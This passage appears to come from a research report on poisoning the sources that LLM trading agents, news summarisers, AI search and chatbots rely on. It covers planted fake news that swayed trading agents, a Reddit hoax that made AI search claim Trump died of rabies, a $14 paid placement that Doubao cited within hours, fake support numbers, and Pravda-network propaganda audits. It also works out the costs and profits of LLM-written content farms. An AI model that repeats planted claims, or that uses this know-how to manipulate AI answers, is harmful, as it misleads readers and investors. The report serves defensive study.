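Results vary much more for trading agents, which decide whether to buy, sell or hold. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a Bitcoin-trading agent on 60 days of data from spring 2023, adding misleading news every day. The planted items made up 69% of everything the agent retrieved, but its decision changed on only 16 of the 60 days (26.67%). Another method filled 73% of the retrieved news but changed only nine decisions.

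Some of those 16 changes may be due to chance. The attacker could also add a bias, such as overconfidence, to the agent's own instructions, which a publisher cannot do. Without the added bias, 14 decisions changed. The effect on profits was erratic. The agent gained 23.5% without any attack and 22.3% under this one, while the three rival attacks left it richer, in one case by 52.7%.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that fabricated market information changed 62% of a trading agent's decisions about 15 US stocks. Two invented reports, of a chief executive's arrest and a finance chief's resignation, changed the decision on every stock in every run. Commands to the model changed only 14% of decisions. A trading agent has a reason to ignore a command to abandon its strategy, but acting on news is part of that strategy.

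The two trading studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Wang and Saxena put the text directly into the model's context and mostly invented dramatic developments, while Liu and colleagues made small changes to real news and let the agent retrieve it. Zhang and Stadie found a similar difference within one system, where a genuine article with one altered fact reversed 32% of opposing forecasts and a wholly invented event reversed 74%. Wang and Saxena also mainly tested an old model, GPT-4o-mini. The newer GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of cases under their five strongest attacks, but it ignored the report of the arrest when it had planned no trade.

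The wording of an article seems to matter more than its publisher's name. Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies or from obscure sites, and the effect was practically identical. When Wang and Saxena removed either the official source mentioned in the arrest report or the breaking-news phrasing, the report's success rate fell from 100% to zero. That result comes from a handful of runs on one stock, so it needs repeating. If it holds, models are influenced by cues that any writer can add but not by the publisher's name, which a careful reader would check first.

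### From forecasts to summaries

None of these experiments measured news summaries, so the reversal rates don't transfer directly. A false report could get into summaries even more often than it reverses forecasts, because a summariser only has to repeat that an event happened, while a forecaster has to infer what the event means for a share price.

The closest evidence on summarisers is the written explanations in Zhang and Stadie's study, which are short prose accounts of the retrieved news. The explanation for Disney listed the invented fine among several new risks, in the same tone as the real ones. If summarisers behave the same way, they will usually present a fabricated event as fact.

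However, unlike a single number, a summary can attribute the claim to one outlet, report a denial next to it, or leave out a minor story. An operator can ask for all of this in the prompt, whereas the forecasting prompt required a number. An attribution such as "according to one regional website" also gives readers something to check.

The experiments also left out genuine reports that contradict the false story, the evidence that most often exposes such a story. Wang and Saxena placed a fabricated claim among as many as 240 other headlines and it still worked every time, but those headlines were general market commentary. Zhang and Stadie used opposing articles, but both were false. For Tarnbrook Valves, a useful test would be to put the insolvency story beside the company's denial and a public register entry, then count how many summaries state the insolvency as fact, attribute it to a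 source, or reject it.

### The Litecoin press release

People make the same mistake without an LLM. On September 13, 2021, the press-release wire GlobeNewswire distributed an announcement that Walmart would accept payments in the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Walmart (2021) said it had no relationship with Litecoin and had not known about the release. GlobeNewswire told readers to disregard the release.

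By then the market had moved. Morris (2021), in *Cryptos crash after Walmart says it doesn’t plan to start accepting Litecoin*, reports that Litecoin's price jumped by more than 33% and then fell below its starting level. NDTV, which carried Reuters' reporting, put the gain at nearly 30%.

The release pointed to a website that didn't work, and SlashGear's *Fake Walmart Litecoin Partnership Claim Briefly Pumps LTC* lists awkward phrasing, grammatical errors and the absence of a matching announcement on Walmart's media site. Despite these warning signs, CNBC and Reuters covered the story as genuine. A Litecoin Foundation employee then shared one of the articles from the foundation's official account, which looked like confirmation from the other party to the deal.

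A pipeline limited to trusted outlets would have collected several reports that morning, all derived from one false text. Comparing them would have shown no disagreement. Checking Walmart's own site would have raised doubts before the denial came out.

### The rabies hoax

In June 2026, AI search summaries repeated a false story that anyone could have rejected without inside knowledge. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, describes an AI answer on the search engine DuckDuckGo that said Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly also died of it. Lenta.ru's *Нейросети начали рассказывать о смерти Трампа от бешенства после укуса вице-президента США* (2026) adds that the search engine Brave gave similar answers, but relies on a Telegram channel for this claim.

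The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members invent misinformation for AI systems to absorb. Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, describes the hoax as sabotage intended to draw attention to problems with AI. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls the group r/poison, reports that it had 46,000 followers by August, seven months after its creation.

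According to *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (Antipov, 2026), fake posts, screenshots and an imitation news site all supported this claim. The hoax therefore resembles the experiments with several planted articles more than those with one. Dellinger also partly blames the AI for combining its sources badly and inventing connections between them. DuckDuckGo's AI tools use other companies' models, including small ones such as GPT-5.4 nano.

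Guerra and colleagues' one test on a heavily covered subject, the Epstein files, suggested that extensive reporting might keep planted claims out. The rabies story is a counterexample, since few people get more coverage than a US president. A data void can form around a very specific claim even when its subject is famous. It probably formed here because genuine reports about Trump don't mention rabies, so a search for the rumour returns mainly the fabricated pages.

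Reporters wrote about this error because readers could see at once that it was absurd. They would probably not cover a false claim that a sixty-person valve maker was insolvent, so publicly known cases are a poor guide to how often systems repeat plausible fabrications.

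## What does manipulation cost, and who pays for it?

The Reddit users behind the rabies hoax wanted to draw attention to problems with AI, and they worked for free. Most people who plant text do it for money, so they will continue only while it is profitable. Between 2010 and 2014, several university teams worked out the finances of an earlier generation of web spam. The prices they reported are out of date, but their studies show where the money came from and which countermeasures hurt spammers.

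### Advertising around other people's news

In *Fashion Crimes*, Moore, Leontiadis and Christin (2011) studied websites that made money from breaking news. From July 2010 to April 2011, they collected Google's list of fast-rising search terms every hour. They searched for each term on Google and Yahoo every four hours until three days after it had dropped off the list. They were looking for "made for AdSense" sites, named after Google's advertising service. A typical site copied a snippet of a news story and surrounded it with advertisements. On one page, only eight words of the article fitted on the screen.

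They found 629 of these sites, and at least one appeared in the results for 77% of the trending terms. Nearly a third of the sites linked to one another in a single cluster, and most of that cluster used just seven hosting networks, so one group may well have run the cluster.

To estimate the number of visitors, the researchers multiplied the number of people searching for each term by the chance that someone clicks on a result in that position, which was 43% for the first result and 17% for the second. This gave about 4.28 million visits a month. They then estimated the income per visit from three kinds of advertising:

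| Advertising | Share of visits that went to sites with it | Income per visit to those sites | Averaged over all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid per click | 94% | 2% of 97 cents, or 1.94 cents | 1.82 cents |
| Banners | 53% | 0.53 cents | 0.28 cents |
| Links that earn a commission on sales | 33% | 2% of 26.5 cents, or 0.53 cents | 0.17 cents |

The 2% is the assumed share of visitors who clicked, while banners earned money on every view. Together the three come to about 2.3 cents per visit, or roughly $97,600 a month for all the sites.

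Costs would reduce this income. Google generally kept 32% of advertising revenue, which would leave about $66,000. Servers for the linked cluster alone would have cost about $21,700 a month. The income estimate is also rough. The 2% click rate is probably too low for pages that contain little but advertisements, while the 97-cent price may be too high because it is based on steadily popular search terms. Many of the trending terms had an estimated price of only 5 cents.

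Ad-filled sites did best where they had little competition. Among terms with fewer than 1,000 searches a day at their peak, 60% had an ad-filled site in the top ten results, compared with 17% of terms with more than 100,000. These sites were also rarer for terms that advertisers paid more for, although their owners would have preferred those terms. Spammers were evidently making money from data voids long before AI summaries existed.

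On February 24, 2011, while Moore and colleagues were collecting data, Google announced a change to its ranking that targeted low-quality sites. The share of ad-filled sites among Google's top ten results fell from 3.1% to 0.47%. But visits from Google fell by only 47%, and visits from Yahoo and Bing rose by 11%. Total estimated income dropped from $106,000 to $74,000 a month. The later figure covers only about six weeks, which is too short a period to tell whether the operators recovered.

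### Hacked websites and replaceable pages

*A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) covers a different kind of spam over a much longer period. Criminals hacked respectable websites, such as a university's, and used their high search rankings to send visitors to unlicensed pharmacies. The researchers ran searches about prescription drugs from April 2010 to September 2013. In late 2010, about 30% of the results redirected visitors this way, and by late 2012 nearly 60% did. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% of the results.

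Google's 2011 change reduced these redirects by only about 2 percentage points. They started rising again in May, and by June their share was 15.5 points higher than in April. Google later stopped telling websites what a visitor had searched for, which the hacked sites had used to decide whom to redirect, but the share of redirects still rose. Google had announced that change in advance so that honest site owners could prepare, which also gave the attackers time.

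Website owners and search engines got faster at removing infections. The median time to clean up a hacked site fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 in late 2013, but the number of infected sites grew considerably over the same period. An attacker whose pages last half as long needs roughly twice as many new ones, and attackers could afford them. Moore and colleagues cite a price of at most $25 for a hacked server.

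Some operators rarely had to replace the sites they hacked. For *Juice* (2013), Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a network of hacked sites that manipulated search rankings. The network was small and its membership changed little, unlike email spam networks. They took this as a sign that defenders put little pressure on it.

### Three banks

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They studied email spam, but the sellers behind it also used search spam and other kinds of advertising. The team collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months, traced the companies that supplied the domains and servers, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation watches and software. They identified the bank that received the money for 76 of the purchases.

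| What the spammer needs | Cost of a replacement, around 2011 | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Web domain | Under $1 when bought in bulk | About 900 accredited registrars |
| Hosting | From $30 a month, or less on hacked computers | Thousands of companies, millions of hacked computers |
| Bank account for card payments | Set-up fees, money held back, and at least five days' wait | Few banks willing to take the risk |

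Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. When Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders four months later, many sellers had changed banks, but only one of the banks was new to the study. They concluded from this that payments were the weakest point in the business, but they hadn't tested what would happen if the banks closed the sellers' accounts.

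Slides by Savage (2013), a member of the same team, break down the finances of this kind of business. Direct costs were 70.8% of revenue, indirect costs were 12.8%, and profit was 16.3%. The people who brought in customers earned commissions of 25% to 60%. If direct costs rise and fall with sales and indirect costs are fixed, the business would make money until it had lost about 56% of its sales. A 31% loss, similar to the fall in visits to the ad-filled sites after Google's change, would cut its profit by more than half but would still leave it profitable.

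A modern content farm that sells advertising has a similar weak point, because it needs an advertising network to pay it. Moore and colleagues found that 81% of the ad-filled sites in their study showed Google's advertisements, so Google could have cut off much of their income as well as their visitors. Google would have lost its share of that income, but the researchers thought good search results were worth more to it.

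### When does planted text pay?

The profit from planted text can be written as:

profit = *N* × *r* − (*W* + *H* + *B*)

Here *N* is the number of readers reached, *r* is the average income from each reader, *W* is the cost of writing, *H* is the cost of hosting, and *B* is the cost of replacing blocked pages and accounts. Blocking also reduces *N*, because it takes time for readers to find a new page.

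The table applies this to three businesses. The two farms earn about 1.55 cents per visit, which is the 2011 figure of 2.3 cents less Google's 32%. The hosting figure of $140 a month comes from the same study. The $14 order is a real purchase, described below. All the other amounts are illustrative: $15 for an article by a freelancer, 5 cents for one by an LLM, $10 a month for replacing a blocked domain, and 25 cents per post for accounts and labour.

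| | Human-written farm | LLM-written farm | Seller of placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 articles a month | 1,000 articles a month | 13 posts for one $14 order |
| Writing | $15,000 | $50 | $0.65 |
| Hosting | $140 | $140 | $0 |
| Replacing blocked pages or accounts | $10 | $10 | $3.25 |
| Total cost | $15,150 | $200 | $3.90 |
| Visits needed to break even | About 980,000 | About 13,000 | None |

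The human-written farm needs about 980 visits per article to break even, and the LLM-written farm needs about 13. An article about a sixty-person valve maker will never attract 980 readers, so no sensible farm would have paid someone to write it. With an LLM, the same article can make money from a few curious suppliers. This plausibly explains why today's farms cover so many small subjects, on which AI summaries have few other sources.

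Cheap writing also makes blocking less effective. If each farm gets 1,200 visits per article and a ranking change removes 31% of them, the human-written farm goes from a monthly profit of about $3,450 to a loss of about $2,300. The LLM-written farm's profit falls from about $18,400 to $12,600, so it still has reason to continue. A search engine would have to remove nearly 99% of its visits to make it unprofitable.

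An AI summary can hurt both farms, because a reader who gets the answer from the summary may never visit the page or see its advertisements. The seller of placements in the third column doesn't have this problem, because the client pays for the posts in advance, the platform hosts them for free, and the posts only need to reach the software that searches for sources.

The client still wants customers, but doesn't need many. If a company earns $15 from each sale, one additional sale covers a $14 order.

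### What $14 buys

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe buying such a placement. They invented a medical imaging technique with a distinctive name and made-up technical terms and measurements. They checked ten AI search products and three search engines and found no trace of it, then paid a Chinese vendor $14, the vendor's lowest price.

The payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44, the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms, including the news portals Sohu and Toutiao. At 19:44, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts and repeated the invented details. The accounts used to publish the posts had previously posted about unrelated commercial subjects.

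The purchase is good evidence that the vendor's posts changed an answer, since nobody else had written about the technique. But it was a single order, and only Doubao is known to have cited the posts. A real company in a crowded market would probably need many more than 13 posts.

The researchers surveyed 13 companies that sell visibility in AI answers and found entry prices from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in China, and from $29 to $2,500 a month among companies serving the English-language market. Most of these companies write content or monitor what chatbots tell users about a client, which can be ordinary marketing. Only a few advertised posting the content across many platforms. The companies' claims about their client numbers and results are sales material.

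In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, the choice of platform made a large difference. They wrote five pairs of matched articles and put one of each pair on a platform that AI products often cite and the other on one they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited platform showed up first in every pair. Among the less favoured platforms, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week. Someone who buys a place on an established platform therefore also gets a better chance of being cited.

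Posting more articles on a good platform brought diminishing returns. Across ten AI products, one article on Sohu received 24 citations and 20 articles received 128, so the average per article fell from 24 to about 6. Each article count was tested with a different invented topic, so the exact rate is uncertain. If the pattern holds, a buyer with a small budget gets good value, and a platform that removes 19 of 20 posts may still leave the most useful one.

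Removing a post doesn't always stop the citations either. In another experiment, the researchers deleted all their articles on the eleventh day, and Doubao was still citing some of them four days later, which gives a vendor extra days of citations for free.

### A paid network in China

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this business on a much larger scale. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor and noted which accounts published them. They used the other clients those accounts promoted to find more accounts, and kept the ones whose posting looked coordinated. They searched three Chinese platforms that host user-written articles: the video site Bilibili, Baidu's Baijiahao and Qihoo 360's 360kuai.

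The researchers identified 3,755 accounts and downloaded the articles from 2,016 of them. Removing genuine news outlets left 1,985 accounts with 466,357 apparent paid placements, dating back to 2019. Only the two articles the researchers ordered are certain to have been paid for. Just 11% of the placements had a known client's name in the title, and software classified the rest from their wording, format or the account's history. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels. The count is therefore approximate, and it leaves out accounts that the searches never reached. One company may not run all the accounts, since several vendors could use the same methods and share accounts.

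Ordinary commerce accounted for 96% of the network's placements for lesser-known brands. Consumer goods made up 36%, health products 17%, financial services 14%, and beauty and education 13% each. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly gambling, sex and counterfeit goods. Respectable companies seem willing to buy this service, perhaps without knowing how the vendor delivers it. The vendors use it too, and 264 of the accounts had advertised companies that sell placements in AI answers.

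Hardly anyone follows these accounts. The median account on Bilibili has 9 followers. One of them, with a name that sounds like a news outlet, has 3 followers and has published 915 articles for 44 clients, yet an AI search engine cited it in an answer about private hospitals. Accounts this small would be worthless to a farm that relied on advertising, but they make sense if the vendor is writing for software to read.

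Between 2024 and 2025, the accounts' main format changed from press releases to ranked lists, such as the ten best anti-wrinkle creams. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, lists rose from 16% to 57% of placements. The lists' titles often include the current year and repeat the words a buyer would search for. Most of the change came through new accounts. It happened as Chinese chatbots were adding web search, but the study can't establish that chatbots caused it.

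For a news pipeline, the accounts' disguise is a greater concern than the face creams they promote. The accounts mix their placements with reposted news and company announcements to look like trade publications. A developer who skimmed the latest headlines could easily add one to a source list. The researchers also set aside 51 accounts of genuine news outlets that were carrying sponsored content, so limiting sources to real publications wouldn't keep out all paid articles.

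The vendor can replace accounts easily. The number of active accounts in the main Bilibili group rose from 349 in 2024 to 850 in 2025, while the number of placements per account hardly changed. Of the accounts that joined in 2025, 56% published no placements in the last 60 days of the study. Bilibili may have restricted some of them, or the vendor may have switched to other accounts.

In one campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming a single bicycle brand from June 2024 to September 2026. At the price Liu and colleagues paid, about $1.08 per post, these articles would cost less than $1,300, and all 466,357 of the network's placements would cost about $500,000. The network's real prices are unknown and could be several times higher, but a mid-sized company could still afford a two-year campaign.

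### How much of it reaches AI answers?

Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI products for recommendations in nine categories that the network's articles target, usually three times each. They also asked which companies sell placements in AI answers, but analysed those responses separately. For the nine categories, they could retrieve 1,580 of the distinct pages cited in the answers, and counted the network's share in three ways.

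| | Written by a network account | Also counting apparent copies | Also counting any page that names the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |
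| All pages | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |

The 4.5% figure is probably too low, because the network's articles also appear on sites that the researchers didn't search. The 20% figure is too high, because it includes honest reviews and news about the clients. The paper says that all nine products cite the network, but ChatGPT does so only under the widest definition. None of the pages ChatGPT cited came from a known network account or matched a known network article.

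The shares also apply only to questions the network was trying to influence, none of which was about news. A random sample of questions would surely produce lower shares. The ChatGPT versions tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are now old, and the researchers couldn't test Doubao from the United States.

Wenxin's share is high because Baidu owns both Wenxin and Baijiahao, and 27% of the citations in Wenxin's answers went to Baijiahao. Of the network accounts that had written about the clients in the test, AI products cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao but only 4 of 391 on Bilibili. A Baijiahao account was therefore about twenty times as likely to be cited as a Bilibili account, so a vendor has reason to concentrate on Baijiahao.

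For a second test, the researchers chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns. They asked eight of the products one question about each client's category, three times. The answers named the client 52% of the time and the category's leading brand 68% of the time.

These lesser-known brands seem to have bought nearly as much attention as the leaders, but the comparison is uncertain because the 334 answers came from only 14 questions, and answers to the same question tend to agree. When the researchers took this into account, the difference between clients and leaders could have been anywhere from 37 points in the leaders' favour to 7 points in the clients' favour. The client appeared in at least 79% of answers in five categories and in no more than 17% in four others.

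More importantly, the 52% is an association and doesn't measure the effect of the placements. Suppose a bicycle maker has good reviews and buys 1,000 articles. A chatbot might recommend it half the time because of the reviews alone. To measure what the articles added, a researcher would need to know how often the chatbot would have named the company without them, and the study has no such comparison. The category leaders can't provide it because they have different reputations.

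Two other results have the same problem. In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page mentioned it, and 15% of the time otherwise. But those pages could include independent reviews, and a well-known brand is likely to appear in both the sources and the answer. The researchers also found no relationship between how many articles a client had bought and how often the answers named it. Extra articles may not help, or companies that chatbots rarely name may buy more of them, which would hide a real effect.

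The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the work as demonstrating that placements are effective. Its limitations section more accurately describes all the results from AI products as associations. An experiment could settle the question by buying placements for a randomly chosen half of a group of obscure brands and asking the same questions before and after. The invented imaging technique comes closer to such a test, but it can't show what happens when there are real competitors.

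The network's claims appear in at least some individual AI answers. Its articles describe the bicycle brand as the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated this in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the bicycle brand's title to commercial promotion. When the researchers asked which companies sell good placements in AI answers, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network advertises.

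Public records seem to help. One client, which gives stock market advice, had received a regulatory penalty, and 19 of 25 answers about its reliability mentioned the penalty, even though some of them cited an article defending the client. That is encouraging for cases like Tarnbrook Valves, where an insolvency register can contradict the planted story. Public records offer less protection against claims about matters that no authority records.

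### Fraud needs fewer readers

A fraudster can earn far more from each reader than an advertiser would pay. Moore and colleagues also studied pages that used trending news to sell fake antivirus software. These pages displayed a false warning that the visitor's computer had a virus, then offered to remove it for a fee. Records from three such operations showed that 2.16% of the people who saw the warning paid, and that they paid $58 on average:

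0.0216 × $58 = $1.25 per visitor

This is about 55 times the 2.3 cents from advertising. The researchers estimated that only 49,000 people a month reached these pages without a browser warning, compared with 4.28 million for the ad-filled sites, but that the fraud still brought in about $61,000. Fraud can therefore be profitable on subjects too obscure for advertising. Readers pay for the fraud directly, while advertisers or clients pay in the other businesses.

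The old fraud of planting fake customer service numbers online works particularly well through AI answers. Someone with a broken washing machine asks for the manufacturer's repair number and gets the fraudster's number from a planted page. In a list of search results, the person might notice that the page doesn't belong to the manufacturer, but an AI answer may give only the number, which the victim can call without opening any page.

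While mapping the placement network, Tang and colleagues found 335 accounts whose titles mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. They excluded these accounts as a different operation and didn't test whether AI products repeated the phone numbers. The count is therefore evidence that such pages exist on platforms that AI products search, but not of how many people called.

That count comes from university researchers, but several of the other known cases come from the security industry, which has a commercial interest in the threat. They include 0din's demonstration that hidden text could add a false support number to Gemini's summary of an email, and Unit 42's scam page with instructions for AI systems that review advertisements. Both usefully describe a method, but neither shows how often it works or how much money victims lose.

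The line between promotion and fraud isn't always clear. The Chinese network's clients include private hospitals, consumer-loan apps and stock-tipping services. The vendor may charge the same price for a misleading article about cat food as for one about a hospital or an investment, but the first might cost a reader a few dollars, while the second could do serious harm, even if the company is real and licensed.

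People can also profit from false news by trading on it. When the fake Walmart announcement pushed up the price of Litecoin by about a third in 2021, anyone who already held $100,000 of it and sold at the peak would have gained around $33,000. A trader doesn't need advertising, customers or a lasting website. The story only has to stay up until the trader sells, so removing it afterward wouldn't affect the profit. Pipelines that send alerts to investors are an obvious target for this attack.

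### When the aim is influence

A political campaign, a government or a company's rival may plant text without expecting any income. The formula above still describes the costs, but losing money doesn't stop the operation. The sponsor decides how much a changed answer is worth and pays until the budget runs out or the goal no longer matters. A rival that wants to take a contract from Tarnbrook Valves could gain more than it spent even if only one customer believed the insolvency story.

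Some of the best defences against commercial spam are much less effective against sites that aren't run for profit. An advertising network can't cut off a site that sells no advertisements, and a bank can't block card payments to a site with no paying customers. The Kalamazoo Beacon, which published 16 stories about a single congressional candidate, had no obvious need for a large audience. Blocking its pages would still reduce the number of people they reach, but lost revenue wouldn't be a reason to close the site if profit was never its purpose.

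Price isn't much of an obstacle either. At $1.08 per post, $10,000 would buy more than 9,000 posts, although the experiment on Sohu suggests that most of them would add little. A careful sponsor would spend the money on a few posts on each of many narrow questions.

Sponsors who want to change opinions have more trouble measuring results than advertising farms or fraudsters do. An advertising farm can see from its income which articles work, and a fraudster can count the payments. A sponsor can check whether a chatbot repeats a claim, but can't easily tell how many people read the answer or believed it. A contractor may therefore report the number of articles published, because that is easy to count and always goes up. Large numbers of planted pages are evidence of spending and of what the contractor can bill for, but weak evidence of influence.

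## Has state propaganda entered chatbots' answers about the news?

State propaganda appears in chatbots' answers, but audits disagree about how often. One found that chatbots repeated false pro-Kremlin claims a third of the time, while another put the figure at 5%. Much of the argument concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites, and whether its operators built it for LLMs to read.

### The Pravda network

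VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, first exposed the network in *Portal Kombat* (2024). It found 193 sites that shared servers, page designs and browser-tab icons. Most were local news portals for places in Russia and Ukraine, some dating from 2013, and many of their stories were harmless items about sport or festivals. Another 41 dated from 2022 and addressed Russian speakers in Ukraine. The five Pravda sites, which began publishing in June 2023, targeted Western countries that support Ukraine. TigerWeb, a Crimea-based web developer, played a central part in creating and running the network, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*.

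The sites publish nothing original. Software copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, then translates them. One French article translated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months, but averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. If they were still publishing at the same rate, that is about three visits per article, too few to support even a site that publishes LLM-written articles to earn advertising revenue.

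EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reports that the Pravda network expanded significantly in the European Union within weeks of being exposed. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the network targets more than eighty countries and regions.

The best-known figure for the network, 3.6 million articles a year, is an estimate based on its publishing rate in early 2025. It comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Researchers at this Washington group counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours, found an average of 213 per site, and scaled it up to 97 sites and a full year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) wrongly gives the figure as the number of articles published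 in 2024.

More than half of the articles in the sample came from one Serbian-language site, so a different set of ten sites could have given a very different total. The true rate was probably higher, because the sample left out some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, a rate of more than 600,000 a year. But these articles are largely copies, and a single text translated for 30 sites counts as 30 articles.

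The American Sunlight Project argued that such a network might be meant for machines. The sites had poor formatting, unreliable scrolling and no search function, which made them unpleasant for people to use but wouldn't affect a crawler. The group called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", or flooding the web with content so that LLMs will repeat a narrative after training on that content or finding it in a search. It also considered two other motives: saturating the internet with pro-Russian material, and making claims more believable by showing them to readers in several places.

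The design is weak evidence of intent. The Pravda sites closely resemble the ones launched from April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the operators may simply have reused an old template. A contractor paid per article would also have little reason to fix the scrolling.

There is better evidence that propagandists have thought of influencing chatbots. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, told a meeting in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI" (quoted in Sadeghi, 2025, *AI and Data Voids*). The remark doesn't establish why anyone built the Pravda sites, but it makes it more reasonable to suspect that they were meant to influence chatbots.

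Israel, like Russia, has been linked to attempts to influence chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published a hundred "reports" and more than half a million words in nine days. The advertising firm that created the site received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The Guardian reported that the aim was to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The spending doesn't show that the campaign changed chatbots' answers.

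### What the audits asked and found

In March 2025, NewsGuard published the audit that made the network famous. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged its conclusions that October in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In summer 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines, using false stories that NewsGuard supplied. Since February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been asking LLMs about the claims it investigates.

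| Audit | Questions | Systems | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 10 chatbots | Of 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% gave no response |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes/no questions, asked eight times per chatbot | 4 chatbots | Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site |
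| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false stories, each put in two ways | 6 chatbots, 4 search engines | Chatbots left the falsehood unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers (7%), search engines in 18 of 120 result pages (15%) |
| Full Fact, first five months | Claims it was about to fact-check | 3 Gemini models, ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 | 39 major errors, with no total number of answers |

Chatbots debunked foreign propaganda stories about three-quarters of the time in an NPR test (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, for example, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. When testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

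The AI summaries above search results did worse than chatbots. NPR collected 62 of these summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Most debunked the stories, but the summaries left them unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Far more people see these summaries than use chatbots for news.

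The comparison with search engines is uncertain. NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if all the relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one accurate link was enough to pass, even if few readers would have clicked on it. This rule favoured the search engines, and they still did worse than the chatbots. But one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex. If Yandex accounted for 12 of the 18 failures, the other three would have had the same 7% failure rate as the chatbots. The test also covered only 15 stories, so a few difficult ones could have produced much of the difference.

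Full Fact's number can't be turned into an error rate. Its lists contain 33 errors from before it published its articles and six from afterwards, and several entries cover more than one model. Most of the errors involve misidentified pictures and videos, such as a fake image of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane, and many have no connection with a foreign state. OpenAI objected that Full Fact used a developer interface and gave the models links to social media posts instead of the images. Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and said that when it retested the same claims on its website, the answers debunked them. The errors are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary users see, but developers often build news pipelines on the same interfaces, sometimes with older, cheaper models.

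### Why the figures differ

A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a "malign actor" who, as DW explains, wanted a text that repeated the false claim. The rest were innocent or leading questions. Someone who asks a chatbot for propaganda and gets it is misusing the product rather than being misled by it. Of the 450 answers, 150 were responses to malign prompts, and about 151 of the 450 repeated a false claim. From the overall figure alone, the failure rate for the innocent and leading questions combined could be anywhere from close to zero to 50%.

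The audits also defined failure differently. Alyukov and colleagues accused NewsGuard of not separating claims that chatbots repeated from claims that they flagged as disinformation. An earlier NewsGuard audit partly supports this complaint. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that, of the audit's 570 answers, 152 repeated the falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. NewsGuard counted both in its headline rate of 31.75%. Without the disclaimed answers, the rate would have been 26.7%, still far above 5%.

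In June 2025 NewsGuard reported a "fail rate" of 40%, but only 28% of the answers contained false information. The other 12% were refusals or other non-responses. A refusal doesn't help readers check a story, but it doesn't mislead them.

NPR's coding shows especially clearly how definitions affect the results. NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it challenged the story at the start, assessed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". Complete failures made up 7% of the chatbots' answers, but including the muddled ones raises this to about 25%, much closer to NewsGuard's figure.

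One of Meta AI's answers shows why the middle category is difficult. When asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it credited the story to the magazine Le Point, but the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Someone who read only the opening would have believed the claim, because Meta AI did not mention until six paragraphs in that it had found no official confirmation.

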